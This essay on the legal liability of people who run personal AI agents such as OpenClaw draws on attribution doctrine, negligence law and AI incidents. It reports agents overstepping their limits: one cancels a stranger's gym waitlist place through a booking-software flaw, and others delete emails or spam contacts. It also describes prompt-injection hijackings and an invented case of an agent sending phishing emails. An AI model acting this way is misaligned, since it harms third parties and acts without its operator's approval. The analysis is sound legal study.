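# Responsibility of individuals who run autonomous AI agents on the public internet

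## What people run, and how it causes harm

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, email or a command line (a window for typing commands to a computer). Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent asked to book a table will find the restaurant, fill in the form, submit it and put the date in a calendar, often with nobody watching. Businesses run agents in large numbers, and since the start of 2026 many private individuals have also run them at home, on their own machines and with their own passwords. Running one requires little: Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, lists a large language model (the kind of AI that produces text), some tools, such as web search, and a set of instructions.

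These agents occasionally harm people who had no part in setting them up, for example by cancelling a stranger's booking or emailing a fraud to someone who falls for it. Somebody has to bear the loss, and it can't be the agent. "Only a legal person can be liable at law," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The person closest to the agent is usually the operator, the individual who sets it up and runs it for personal purposes (some laws say "deployer" or "user"). Whether the operator should bear the loss depends largely on how these programs work and on what exactly went wrong.

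### How a personal agent works

OpenClaw is the best-known program of this sort. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project, and by the end of January it had been renamed twice and had gained a very large following. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, describes it as an open source tool that runs on the user's own device and works through messaging apps.

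Strictly speaking, OpenClaw is an agent framework: the program that connects a model to tools, memory and accounts. It contains no AI model. The operator chooses one, usually from a model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the framework contacts that model over the internet. So a "self-hosted" agent is only half at home. The part that acts runs in the operator's house, and the part that works out the next step runs in a company's data centre. (Some operators run a smaller model at home as well, and then no provider sees anything.)

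When an operator texts the agent a request to book Friday's gym class, the framework combines that message with its standing instructions, some notes from earlier conversations and a list of the available tools, and sends everything to the model. The model returns text, which is sometimes an answer for the operator but more often a request to use a tool, such as opening the gym's website. The framework carries out the request on the operator's machine, adds the result to the earlier material and sends it all to the model again. This can repeat dozens of times, without anyone having to do anything, before the model returns a final answer. An operator can have the framework wait for approval before certain steps, but someone using the agent to avoid a chore has an obvious reason to turn that off.

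The loop can also start on a schedule, without a message. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had OpenClaw send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). A scheduled agent may run while its operator sleeps, which makes it hard to apply any rule that expects the operator to supervise. The framework also stores the agent's memory in files on the operator's disk, so a preference or bad instruction that the agent picks up on Monday can still affect what it does on Friday. Operators can also add skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give the agent new abilities. Other users write many of these and share them through a public directory, so an operator who installs skills may be relying on the work of several strangers.

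Much of the danger comes from the agent's privileges. A program normally inherits the powers of the user account that starts it. If that account can read tax returns, delete photographs and open a browser already logged in to the bank, the agent can too, unless the operator runs it in a separate account or on a separate machine. An agent has broad permissions when it has standing access to accounts, files, money or commands and may use them without asking each time. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, lists calendars, email and payment services among the things OpenClaw connects to. When an agent with such access uses a website, its requests come from the operator's login and home internet address, so whoever runs the website can't easily tell whether the operator or the agent wrote them.

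### The people around the agent

The operator picks the model, connects the accounts, sets the tasks and can shut the agent down, but has much less control over what it does at any given step.

The framework's author writes the program that turns the model's text into actions. OpenClaw is free and open source, so anyone can copy and alter it, and an operator may well be running a version, or a set of skills, that Steinberger has never seen. The model provider trains the model and sells access to it. OpenClaw is not an Anthropic product, as The Next Web points out, but Anthropic can still decide who uses its models and on what terms. In April 2026 it cut Claude subscribers off from using OpenClaw because of the cost. A provider also decides, through training, what the model will refuse. Steinberger told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually reject behaviour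 like that in the gym case below. If he is right, the safety of any home set-up depends partly on the model provider and partly on the operator's choice of model.

The platform is the website or online service on which the agent acts. It may be a victim, its owner may have failed to secure it, or both. The injured outsider agreed to nothing and may never learn that an agent was involved. Sometimes a hijacker takes over someone else's agent. Delaney listed four parties who might be liable: the user who set the task, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, and the operator of the vulnerable system.

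### Overreach, hijacking and careless set-up

Overreach occurs when an agent, without outside interference, pursues its operator's task by means the operator did not approve. In an interview with Tuquero, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared it to losing to a chess program, which is only pursuing its objectives even though the loser may not like the result. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University attributed overreach to developers training models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with things everyone takes for granted, such as not breaking into systems.

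Operators are often the ones harmed. Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete or archive, and it began deleting them, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* (2026). After Boyd gave his agent access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, which may have been a malfunction rather than a means to some goal. Outsiders can be harmed more seriously. Tom's Hardware covered an agent known as MJ Rathbun that published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Nobody knows how common such incidents are in people's homes. The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute logged 19 unauthorised actions over 122 test runs, but a laboratory rate doesn't transfer to home use.

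Hijacking occurs when an outsider gains control of what someone else's agent does. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the hijacker places instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. This works because the model receives the operator's request and the outside text as a single sequence, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from content it should only read. Some models follow injected instructions more often than others.

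Willison has long worried that people can coax agents into malicious acts because agents take instructions in plain English. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, describes a demonstration in which the researcher Matvey Kukuy emailed an OpenClaw agent a message containing an instruction, and the agent immediately acted on it. A more elaborate attack, in January 2026, went through Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attacker hid an instruction in the title of what looked like a performance report, then used several further flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, as Krebs on Security (2026) recounts. Developers who installed the update had done nothing unusual, but the attack extended their trust in Cline to a second agent they had never chosen.

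Careless set-up can cause harm even when the model behaves as intended and no skilled attacker is involved. A framework like OpenClaw has a control panel, a page where the operator gives orders and changes settings. If the operator leaves that page open to the internet without a password, anyone who finds it can do the same. Operators can also expose their API keys, which are strings of characters that work as passwords between programs. An operator who pastes one into a public file lets strangers use the account behind it, possibly without using the agent at all. ADM+S warned that OpenClaw exposes systems to public access unless the operator makes a few small changes, and that installing it securely takes some time and technical know-how. Many of the people OpenClaw appeals to have neither the time nor the know-how.

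These routes overlap in practice. Leaving a control panel open is careless, and if an attacker uses it, the case is also a hijacking. The routes are still worth distinguishing because they leave different people to blame. A hijacking is the work of a criminal who meant the harm, though often one whom nobody can find. In careless set-up, the operator failed to do something they could have done. Overreach, which came to public attention through a case about a pilates class, can happen without ill will or an obvious lapse by anyone.

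### The gym booking

The incident happened in April 2026 (the AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* entry gives the 30th) and became public on 10 August, when the ABC reported it as possibly the first known autonomous cyber attack in Australia. The ABC called the operator only Andrew, but later reports identified him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at the Australian software company Affinda. He ran OpenClaw on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and messaged it over WhatsApp. The agent already managed his email and calendar and booked restaurants for him, according to a BBC report that appeared in Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. Classes at his gym filled up quickly, and Bird explained in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that he had tired of refreshing the page and wanted a bot to do the annoying part.

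The agent booked Bird in. Within minutes it also told him it had found a way to reserve classes beyond the gym's booking window, by weeks in some reports and months in others. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that, as a test, it had cancelled the first person's place on the waitlist, and that he was now third.

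An ordinary flaw in the gym's booking software made this possible. The software had an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other programs could send it requests. Well-built software checks who sent each request and whether that person may do this particular thing to this particular record. The second check is called the authorisation check. The booking software made it when someone created a reservation or joined a waitlist, and it refused requests on another member's behalf with "403 Forbidden", the standard response. The developers had left the check out for cancellations, so one member's account could cancel another member's place.

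Bird told the agent to undo it, but it couldn't. The software hadn't checked permission to remove the stranger from the waitlist, but it did check permission to join on someone else's behalf. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back. According to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*, the agent apologized and wrote that a dry run would have been better than a live call. Bird then asked it to email the software provider and disclose the flaw. The agent sent him a draft on WhatsApp, and he answered, "Yeah, send it." That email is the only action in the reports that waited for his approval.

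Nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, classed the episode as "specification gaming", meaning that the agent reached the objective by a shortcut that conflicted with what the user intended. The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

Some people doubt that the incident happened. Bird's employer sells AI products and could benefit from a story about a frighteningly capable agent. Information Age found that suspicion at the top of a Reddit thread, and several readers of the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) shared it. Bird has since deleted his post and declined to speak to the BBC. The software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. ASD based its statement on the ABC's report, so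 the statement adds no confirmation. The only evidence is Bird's account and the messages the ABC printed, but these are detailed and technically plausible, and they are enough to work out who would be liable.

It is harder to tell whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Bird asked to move up. In the ABC's wording, as Schneier quotes it, Bird asked whether it was possible, and the agent then "came back" and told him that it "had kicked another gym-goer off the list" as part of testing its capabilities. "Had kicked" could describe a removal made a few seconds after his question or one made before it.

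Other outlets have read the ABC story both ways. The Next Web's longer article says the ABC put the first cancellation before Bird had asked for anything. In the Men's Fitness account, the agent likewise answers Bird's question by saying it had already removed the person at the front. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the request first, as do the BBC report, Information Age, Fox News, The Next Web's other article, and *Week in review* (2026) from AUSCERT, Australia's cyber emergency response team. The six-to-two majority is weak evidence because the accounts all rely on the same ABC story. The gym's server logs or the framework's records could show which came first. The Next Web gives a time for the message about the failed undo, 8.48pm, but none for the cancellation.

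The security researcher Florian Roth argued, according to The Next Web, that talk of a runaway agent is misleading, because Bird explicitly asked about first place when no legitimate feature could give it to him. If the request came first, Roth has a point, since nobody gets to the top of a waitlist without passing the others. But Bird asked whether it was possible, and as Fox News points out, he did not tell the agent to remove anyone. Lawrence Bonk of Engadget thought the criticism was unfair for another reason, which is that AI companies advertise agents for exactly this kind of booking, and customers can hardly be expected to add "without any hacking".

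If the cancellation came first, Roth's argument fails, because Bird had asked for a booking and none of his requests involved any other member. Bird can still be faulted for running an agent on a live system with the power to make such a cancellation, and for not having it check with him.

On either version, Bird already knew when he asked about the waitlist that the agent had got past the gym's booking limit. That was a warning about the agent's methods, as it would have been about a human assistant's. He either asked for more despite the warning, if the cancellation came after his question, or got the warning too late to help the stranger, if it came before. Delaney thought the user's liability would turn on three questions: how much the user had permitted, whether the danger was reasonably foreseeable, and whether the agent was acting in trade or commerce. The order of events, within a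 few minutes one evening in April, could change the answers to the first two.

### Dana's agent

The gym case involved no hijacker, and the only reported loss was a place in a queue. An invented case supplies what it lacks.

Dana runs an agent on a computer at home. It has broad permissions over her email, a browser and the command line. During a scheduled run one night, it reads a web page where a stranger has planted instructions, and it follows them. By morning it has sent 20,000 phishing emails, which pose as messages from a trusted sender to get money or passwords from the reader. Twelve recipients are deceived and lose a total of $60,000. The agent has also tested a clinic's server for ways in. The clinic's staff notice, bring in help to find out what happened, and spend $8,000 on the response.

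Dana wanted none of this and learned of it only afterwards. The hijacker is plainly the most to blame, but suppose nobody can identify the hijacker, as is common. The twelve and the clinic can then try to recover their money from Dana, the framework's author or the model provider, or bear the losses themselves. The twelve lost an average of $5,000 each, which is painful for a household but hardly worth a lawsuit on its own. Paying the full $68,000 would be a serious matter for Dana. The harm is entirely financial, with no injuries or property damage. Each of the twelve was deceived by a message, whereas the clinic's server was contacted by a machine and nobody there was deceived.

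No one could tell from the emails in this story how careful Dana had been. She may have updated the software every week and followed the official advice, or she may have installed it in one evening by following a video and never looked at the settings again.

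## Whose act it is when an agent acts

A court has to decide whose conduct it is judging before it can ask whether anyone was careless. Attribution is the step of assigning an act, and sometimes the intention behind it, to a particular person. The answer is usually too obvious to need discussion. If Bird had removed the stranger from the waitlist himself, the removal would have been his act, and any argument would have started with whether it was wrongful. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate attribution from legal status, which is whether something is a person in law. They write that attribution "can operate without status" (quoted by the law firm Jones Walker), so a court can attribute what software did to someone without treating the software as a legal person.

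Bird himself installed the framework, connected his accounts and sent the messages. Those acts are his on any theory, and he could be liable for doing them carelessly even if the removal was nobody's act. If the removal is also attributed to him, he could be liable for that too, perhaps even if he had been careful beforehand. Whether it is attributed to him depends on whether the agent is best seen as his tool, as something like his employee, or as so independent that its acts are nobody's.

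### The agent as a tool

Courts mostly start from the idea that software is a thing people use. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, conclude that current law treats an AI as just another piece of property almost everywhere. In their most visible recent examples, courts and officials refused to recognise an AI as an inventor under patent law or an author under copyright law. In a case about unauthorised access, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, also called an agent a tool and not a person. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, described the machines of the time as agents or instruments of the people and companies behind them, but thought that fully autonomous machines might be quite different.

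If the agent is a tool, the removal was Bird's act, just as if he had clicked "cancel", whether it came before or after his question about the waitlist. The stranger then has someone to sue. But we attribute a hammer blow to the person holding the hammer because that person chose where to strike, and Bird chose neither the target nor the method. Mukherjee and Chang find the same difficulty in copyright law, where courts look for whoever in effect pushed the copy button, and there may be no such person when an agent works from a general request.

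Calling the removal Bird's act also doesn't make it deliberate. Many legal wrongs require intention or knowledge, and a person who had neither doesn't acquire them by using a tool.

When someone else uses a tool, the act may not be the owner's either. Dana's agent ran on her computer and under her accounts, but the hijacker was using it on the night of the phishing emails. Criminal law has long held that a person who commits a crime through a blameless intermediary, or "innocent agent", is the one who committed it, and Mukherjee and Chang think an AI fits that role perfectly. On that reading, the emails were the hijacker's act, and Dana only owned the tool used to send them.

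### The operator as a principal

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. The best-known consequence is vicarious liability, meaning liability for a wrong committed by someone else, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake. Applied to the gym case, the analogy runs like this:

1. Someone who has another act for them, under their control, answers for wrongs the other commits in doing the job.
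2. Bird had the agent act for him, under his control.
3. Removing the stranger was part of the job.
4. The agent committed a wrong by removing the stranger.
5. So Bird answers for it.

Premise 1 is settled for employers, though people who hire an independent contractor usually escape this kind of liability. Premise 2 is at least half true. Bird gave the orders and could shut the agent down, but the agent found its own methods. Mukherjee and Chang think this independence weakens the supervision that the doctrine assumes. But employees find their own methods too, and the test is whether the employer has the right to control them, even if the employer doesn't use it.

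Premise 3 is plausible. ASD described the removal as something the user "didn't explicitly approve", but employers are often liable for things they never approved. A human assistant who took a rival's name off the list to get the boss into a class would still have been doing the job, though badly. The premise is weaker if the agent removed the stranger before Bird had asked about the waitlist, because the agent would then have been running a test that nobody wanted.

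The argument fails at premise 4. Vicarious liability is normally derivative, meaning that the employer is liable because the employee did wrong, so it requires an employee who is a legal person and at fault. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, point out that an AI can be neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense, because both must be persons. The standard American definition of agency also requires the agent's consent. Software owes no legal duties that it could breach, so it commits no wrong for which Bird could be vicariously liable.

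This has an odd result. If Bird had employed a student to manage his bookings, and the student had found and used the flaw, Bird might be liable for the student's wrong even if he had not been careless himself. He would avoid that liability by using software for the same job.

In ancient Rome, masters were liable for business transacted by the people they enslaved, who had no legal personality. As Mukherjee and Chang describe the rules, a master was liable in full for a deal he had ordered, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund he had entrusted to the enslaved person. These rules covered deals, not injuries, but they show that a legal system can hold someone liable for the acts of another whom it refuses to recognise as a person, and can vary that liability with the authority given.

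In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin keep the useful part of the analogy between programs and human agents without treating the program as a wrongdoer. Current AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using software. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge the people behind the program by objective standards, which compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they were actually thinking. Where necessary, they would also have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

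Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker understood the threatening effect of the words, because it feared that people would otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that software has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

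The operator pays any damages, not the software. If operators are liable for carelessness where someone acting in person would be liable only for what they meant to do, some people will stop running useful agents. This loss of liberty seems small for an agent that books gym sessions, and the operator chose to hand over the task. The objection to this liability is more serious when an agent publishes opinions.

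It is also unclear whether the court should judge the agent's conduct or the operator's. Ayres and Balkin write that holding agents to objective standards means holding people to reasonable care, as if these were the same test. In the gym case the two tests can give different results. If the court judges the agent's conduct and holds Bird responsible for it, he loses, because a reasonable assistant would not have cancelled a stranger's place. If it judges Bird's own conduct, he loses only if a reasonable operator would have foreseen the danger and guarded against it. The first test is close to real vicarious liability, while the second is ordinary negligence, which a court can apply with hardly any need for the principal analogy. Much of the essay points to the second, including its advice that users take care in what they ask for and check what comes back.

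The remaining problem is what a reasonable operator can foresee. Mukherjee and Chang warn that any user of an autonomous system can point to a general and lawful instruction, and that the system's autonomy makes both the risk and the standard of care unclear. They propose that courts examine the goals the system pursued, what it could predict and its safeguards, then judge the user by what the user knew or could have known about these. Under that test, it would matter whether Bird had heard, before the agent removed the stranger, how it got round the booking limit.

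Gervais and Nay propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, also without making the AI a person. In the message Schneier quotes, the agent wrote, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", which looks more like a deliberate act than a slip. Even if a court agreed, it would still have to decide whether the intention should count as Bird's.

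### Contracts made by software

Legislatures settled much of this for contracts long ago. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act, as enacted in Massachusetts (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So if Bird's agent books a $30 class, he can't refuse to pay merely because he never saw the booking page.

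The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more explicit rule in July 2024, as part of a model law that binds nobody until a country enacts it. The model law is meant to enable automation in international contracts (UN Information Service, 2024). Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to deny this.

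The rule does not transfer easily to injuries, because contract rules deal with people who chose to do business with each other. Ayres and Balkin nevertheless cite Connecticut's version of section 14 in support of their principal analogy. An official commentary in the records of the Alaska Legislature describes UETA's model case as two willing parties conducting a transaction electronically, and adds that the act leaves the substantive rules of contract unaffected. The person at the top of the waitlist had made no deal with Bird. A contract rule also protects someone who relied on what the software appeared to agree to, whereas tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) is about whether somebody should pay for a loss. The last paragraph of article 7 leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law. Even if a court borrowed the rule and called the removal Bird's act, it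 would still have to decide whether he had wronged anyone.

### When nobody seems responsible

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could predict or control. The maker or operator of a learning machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (Matthias, quoted in Mukherjee and Chang), so nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do. In the gym case, Bird didn't know about the flaw, Anthropic had presumably never heard of the gym, and Steinberger had written a general-purpose program.

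Much of the argument's force comes from describing the harm very precisely. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would cancel that person's place on that evening, but it was much easier to predict that an agent with live access to a booking system might do something its operator didn't want. Negligence usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The gap also narrows a little once we include the company that left out the authorisation check, which was an ordinary human mistake. There may still be cases in which everyone took reasonable care and someone was hurt anyway. Such cases exist without AI too, and the law can make someone pay without blaming them, as it does with the owners of some dangerous animals.

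Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law has no exception for individuals, so it would cover a hobbyist as well as a model provider. The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation (whether the defendant's conduct led to the harm) and foreseeability, and may offer evidence of comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to someone else).

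Those exceptions were a response to a complaint from the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The two groups feared that an earlier version of the bill would keep out all evidence about the AI's behaviour, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Amendments of 2 September clarified which defences and evidence remained, according to a later floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The committee knew of nobody who had won with the forbidden defence. Its one example of an attempt was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay a passenger $812.02 in damages and fees.

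AB 316 therefore has a limited effect. Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case, and the statute doesn't make the agent's act the operator's. If the gym had been in California, Bird could not have defended himself by saying that the agent did it on its own, but he could have argued that he had no way to foresee the missing authorisation check and that the software company was to blame for it. Much of the evidence for the barred defence would be admissible in support of these arguments. Dana could still argue that the hijacker was to blame.

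The opposite worry is that the wrong person is held responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the human nearest to an automated system may likewise absorb the blame, despite having had little control. Mukherjee and Chang recount that after an Uber test vehicle killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. They also cite a Tesla driver who was using Autopilot and pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter.

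The Uber case is an imperfect example, because federal investigators found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road, and the nearest human can also be the one at fault. A home operator also has more choice than an employee in a test car, since he decides whether to run the agent and what it may access. But Bird couldn't inspect the model's training or the gym's code, and a booking made through his login is easier to trace to him than to anyone else. Elish's point matters mostly for dividing the blame. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that Bird's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy the accelerant and the broken authorisation the vulnerability. Comparative fault lets a court split the loss along such lines if someone brings the other parties into the case.

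### Duties for the agent itself

Some scholars would put legal duties on the agent. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Others would go further by making advanced AI a legal person, requiring insurance to compensate victims, and holding its creators liable only in egregious cases. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons". Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood.

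If the agent had refused to cancel another member's place, the stranger would have been spared the problem. Holding the agent itself to the law works much less well for compensating victims, because the agent has no money, and making it the defendant could shield the people who do. Giving agents legal duties without personhood might be more useful to a victim. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer, which is now missing when an agent causes the harm. If the law recognised that an agent could breach a duty, it would come closer to supplying one, and the operator could be made to pay.

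## The duty to take reasonable care

An operator can be liable for their own acts, however a court treats the agent's. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, and it is the main way to get compensation when the two sides have no contract. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) lists what a claimant in the United States has to prove: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. The requirements in English law are much the same. When the agent belongs to a hobbyist, the court can easily reject the claim for lack of a duty of care, before considering how careful the operator was.

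Few cases about AI have reached the English courts. The nearest thing to guidance is a Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement binds no court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Its main conclusion is that the ordinary law of negligence can deal with AI. A careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement. The user must also have owed the victim a duty of care, and whether a hobbyist owes one to strangers depends mostly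 on the kind of harm.

### Strangers on the internet

Hobbies get no exemption. A weekend cyclist has to look out for pedestrians just as a courier does, without knowing any of them.

In the United States, the usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. Under section 7 of its volume on physical and emotional harm, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care. Physical harm covers bodily injury and damage to land or tangible property. Suppose an agent controls the heating in its operator's flat and turns it off during a freeze to save money. The pipes burst and flood the flat below. The operator owed the neighbour this duty even if they had never met.

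The law is much less favourable to victims of other kinds of harm. Herbosch finds no overarching duty on people who deploy AI. Whether they owe a duty depends on their relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient. Most people whom a home agent might harm have no relationship with its operator.

English law reaches a similar result with a different test. Courts treat the duty as settled when a careless act foreseeably injures someone or damages their property. In a new kind of case, they consider whether harm to someone like the claimant was foreseeable, whether the parties had a close enough relationship (proximity), and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Physical distance matters little to proximity, so a bank can have a proximate relationship with a company abroad that it knows will rely on its reference. Dana could perhaps have foreseen that somebody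 would lose money if her email account fell into the wrong hands, but only the emails connected her to the twelve people who lost money.

### When the only loss is money

A purely economic loss is a financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. People ordinarily have no duty to avoid causing such a loss through carelessness. Herbosch notes that the Restatement's volume on economic harm opens with this rule.

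The English case of *Spartan Steel* (1973) shows how fine the rule's distinctions can be. Workmen digging up a road carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal ruined in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal. It recovered nothing for the further batches it could have melted while the power was off, because that loss didn't come from damage to its property.

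The rule exists mainly because financial losses spread so far. One severed cable can stop work at a hundred businesses, and then at their customers. Laytons' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Legal Liability* overstates the rule by saying that negligence claims for pure economic loss are impossible. There are exceptions, chiefly where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances, as a bank may do by giving a reference. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* reports the opposite emphasis in the UKJT's draft, in which the analysis is "essentially the same" for physical and economic loss. The steps may be the same, but a stranger's claim for purely financial loss usually fails at the first one.

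The twelve phishing victims are in that position. They lost $60,000, but they were not injured, none of their property was damaged, and Dana had promised them nothing. Their claim would probably fail even if she had never looked at her agent's settings.

There is a decent argument for an exception, because the rule works best against losses that spread from an injury to somebody else, and the emails targeted the twelve directly. Some courts have relaxed the rule. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed employees of UPMC, a hospital group, to sue in negligence for purely financial losses after thieves stole their details in a data breach and used them to file false tax returns. But UPMC had required those employees to hand over the data, whereas Dana had collected nothing from the twelve. Her possible liability would also have had no natural limit. Only 0.06% of the 20,000 recipients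 fell for the emails. If 1% had, with the same average loss, the total would have been $1 million for the same lapse.

The clinic spent $8,000 investigating what the agent had done to its server and found no damage, so this loss is also purely economic. If the agent had wrecked equipment, the clinic could have claimed for the equipment and probably for the investigation. Deleted records would be a harder case, since courts disagree about whether data counts as property. If a patient had been injured because a machine stopped working, section 7 would have applied. Dana might have been equally careless in all of these cases. Computer misuse law makes it easier to recover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it has its own requirements.

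The gym member faces a different problem. Negligence requires actual damage, and a place on a waitlist has no price. Australian courts can be flexible about who may claim for economic loss. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), the High Court let potato growers recover lost export sales after a company supplied diseased seed to a nearby farm, partly because the growers were an identifiable group who couldn't protect themselves. The person in position one was also identifiable, but hadn't lost sales or anything else a court could value. So a negligence claim against Bird would almost certainly fail, whether the cancellation came before or after his question.

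### How much care is enough

Where there is a duty, the claimant must still show that the operator breached it. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The attendant who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. If a precaution costs *B* a year and reduces the yearly probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *q*, leaving it out is careless when

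*B* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

Hand concluded that somebody should have been aboard the barge during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. He left open whether the attendant could have gone ashore for the night. An agent that runs while its operator sleeps raises roughly the same question.

Here is an example with invented figures. An operator could make the agent wait for approval before any irreversible action. Reviewing the requests would take five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year, which costs roughly $600 at $20 an hour. Without approval, there is a 3% chance each year that the agent will cause $50,000 of damage to somebody's property, an expected loss of $1,500 a year. This is more than the cost of reviewing the requests, so the operator clearly has a duty to require approval.

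Omitting approval is careless if approval would reduce that chance by more than 1.2 percentage points, because it would then prevent more damage on average than the $600 a year it costs. Reducing the chance to 1% would prevent an average of $1,000 of damage a year, which meets this test, but reducing it only to 2% would prevent $500, which does not.

Changing any of these figures can change the result. With a possible loss of $68,000, the total in Dana's case, a reduction of one percentage point is worth $680 and approval becomes obligatory again. If the operator's time is worth $40 an hour, approval costs about $1,200 and even the larger reduction doesn't justify it. This is awkward, because it lets well-paid people take less care to avoid harming strangers. Nobody has reliable figures for how often home agents cause damage, so no court could do this calculation confidently. Under Section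 3 of the Restatement, courts should weigh the same considerations but don't need to put a number on them. The formula is still useful for showing what the parties should argue about, especially how much a precaution would have helped.

Requiring approval may reduce risk less than it seems to. Herbosch describes "alert fatigue", in which people who must constantly override warnings stop paying attention to the ones that matter. An operator who gets forty requests a day will soon approve them unread, and approval may then reduce the risk by one point or less instead of two. Asking about fewer actions could then take less effort and prevent more harm, provided they are the right ones. Bird's agent waited for approval before emailing the software company about the flaw, but cancelled a stranger's place without waiting for approval.

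Reasonable care also depends on what the operator already knows about the agent. According to Pinsent Masons, the UKJT gives "failing to intervene when errors first emerged" as an example of contributory negligence, which reduces the damages a harmed user can recover. The same failure should count as a breach when the user's agent harms someone else. In the version of events where Bird asked about the waitlist first, he had just learned that the agent had got past the booking limit, and he could have told it in a few seconds to stay within the gym's rules.

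### The amateur and the expert

The reasonable person is imaginary, so a court has to decide how much this person knows about computers. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a door handle that an English householder had fitted himself came off in a visitor's hand, and the visitor fell. The Court of Appeal held the householder to the standard of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter, regardless of his own ability. He didn't have to match a professional working for pay, and he won the case.

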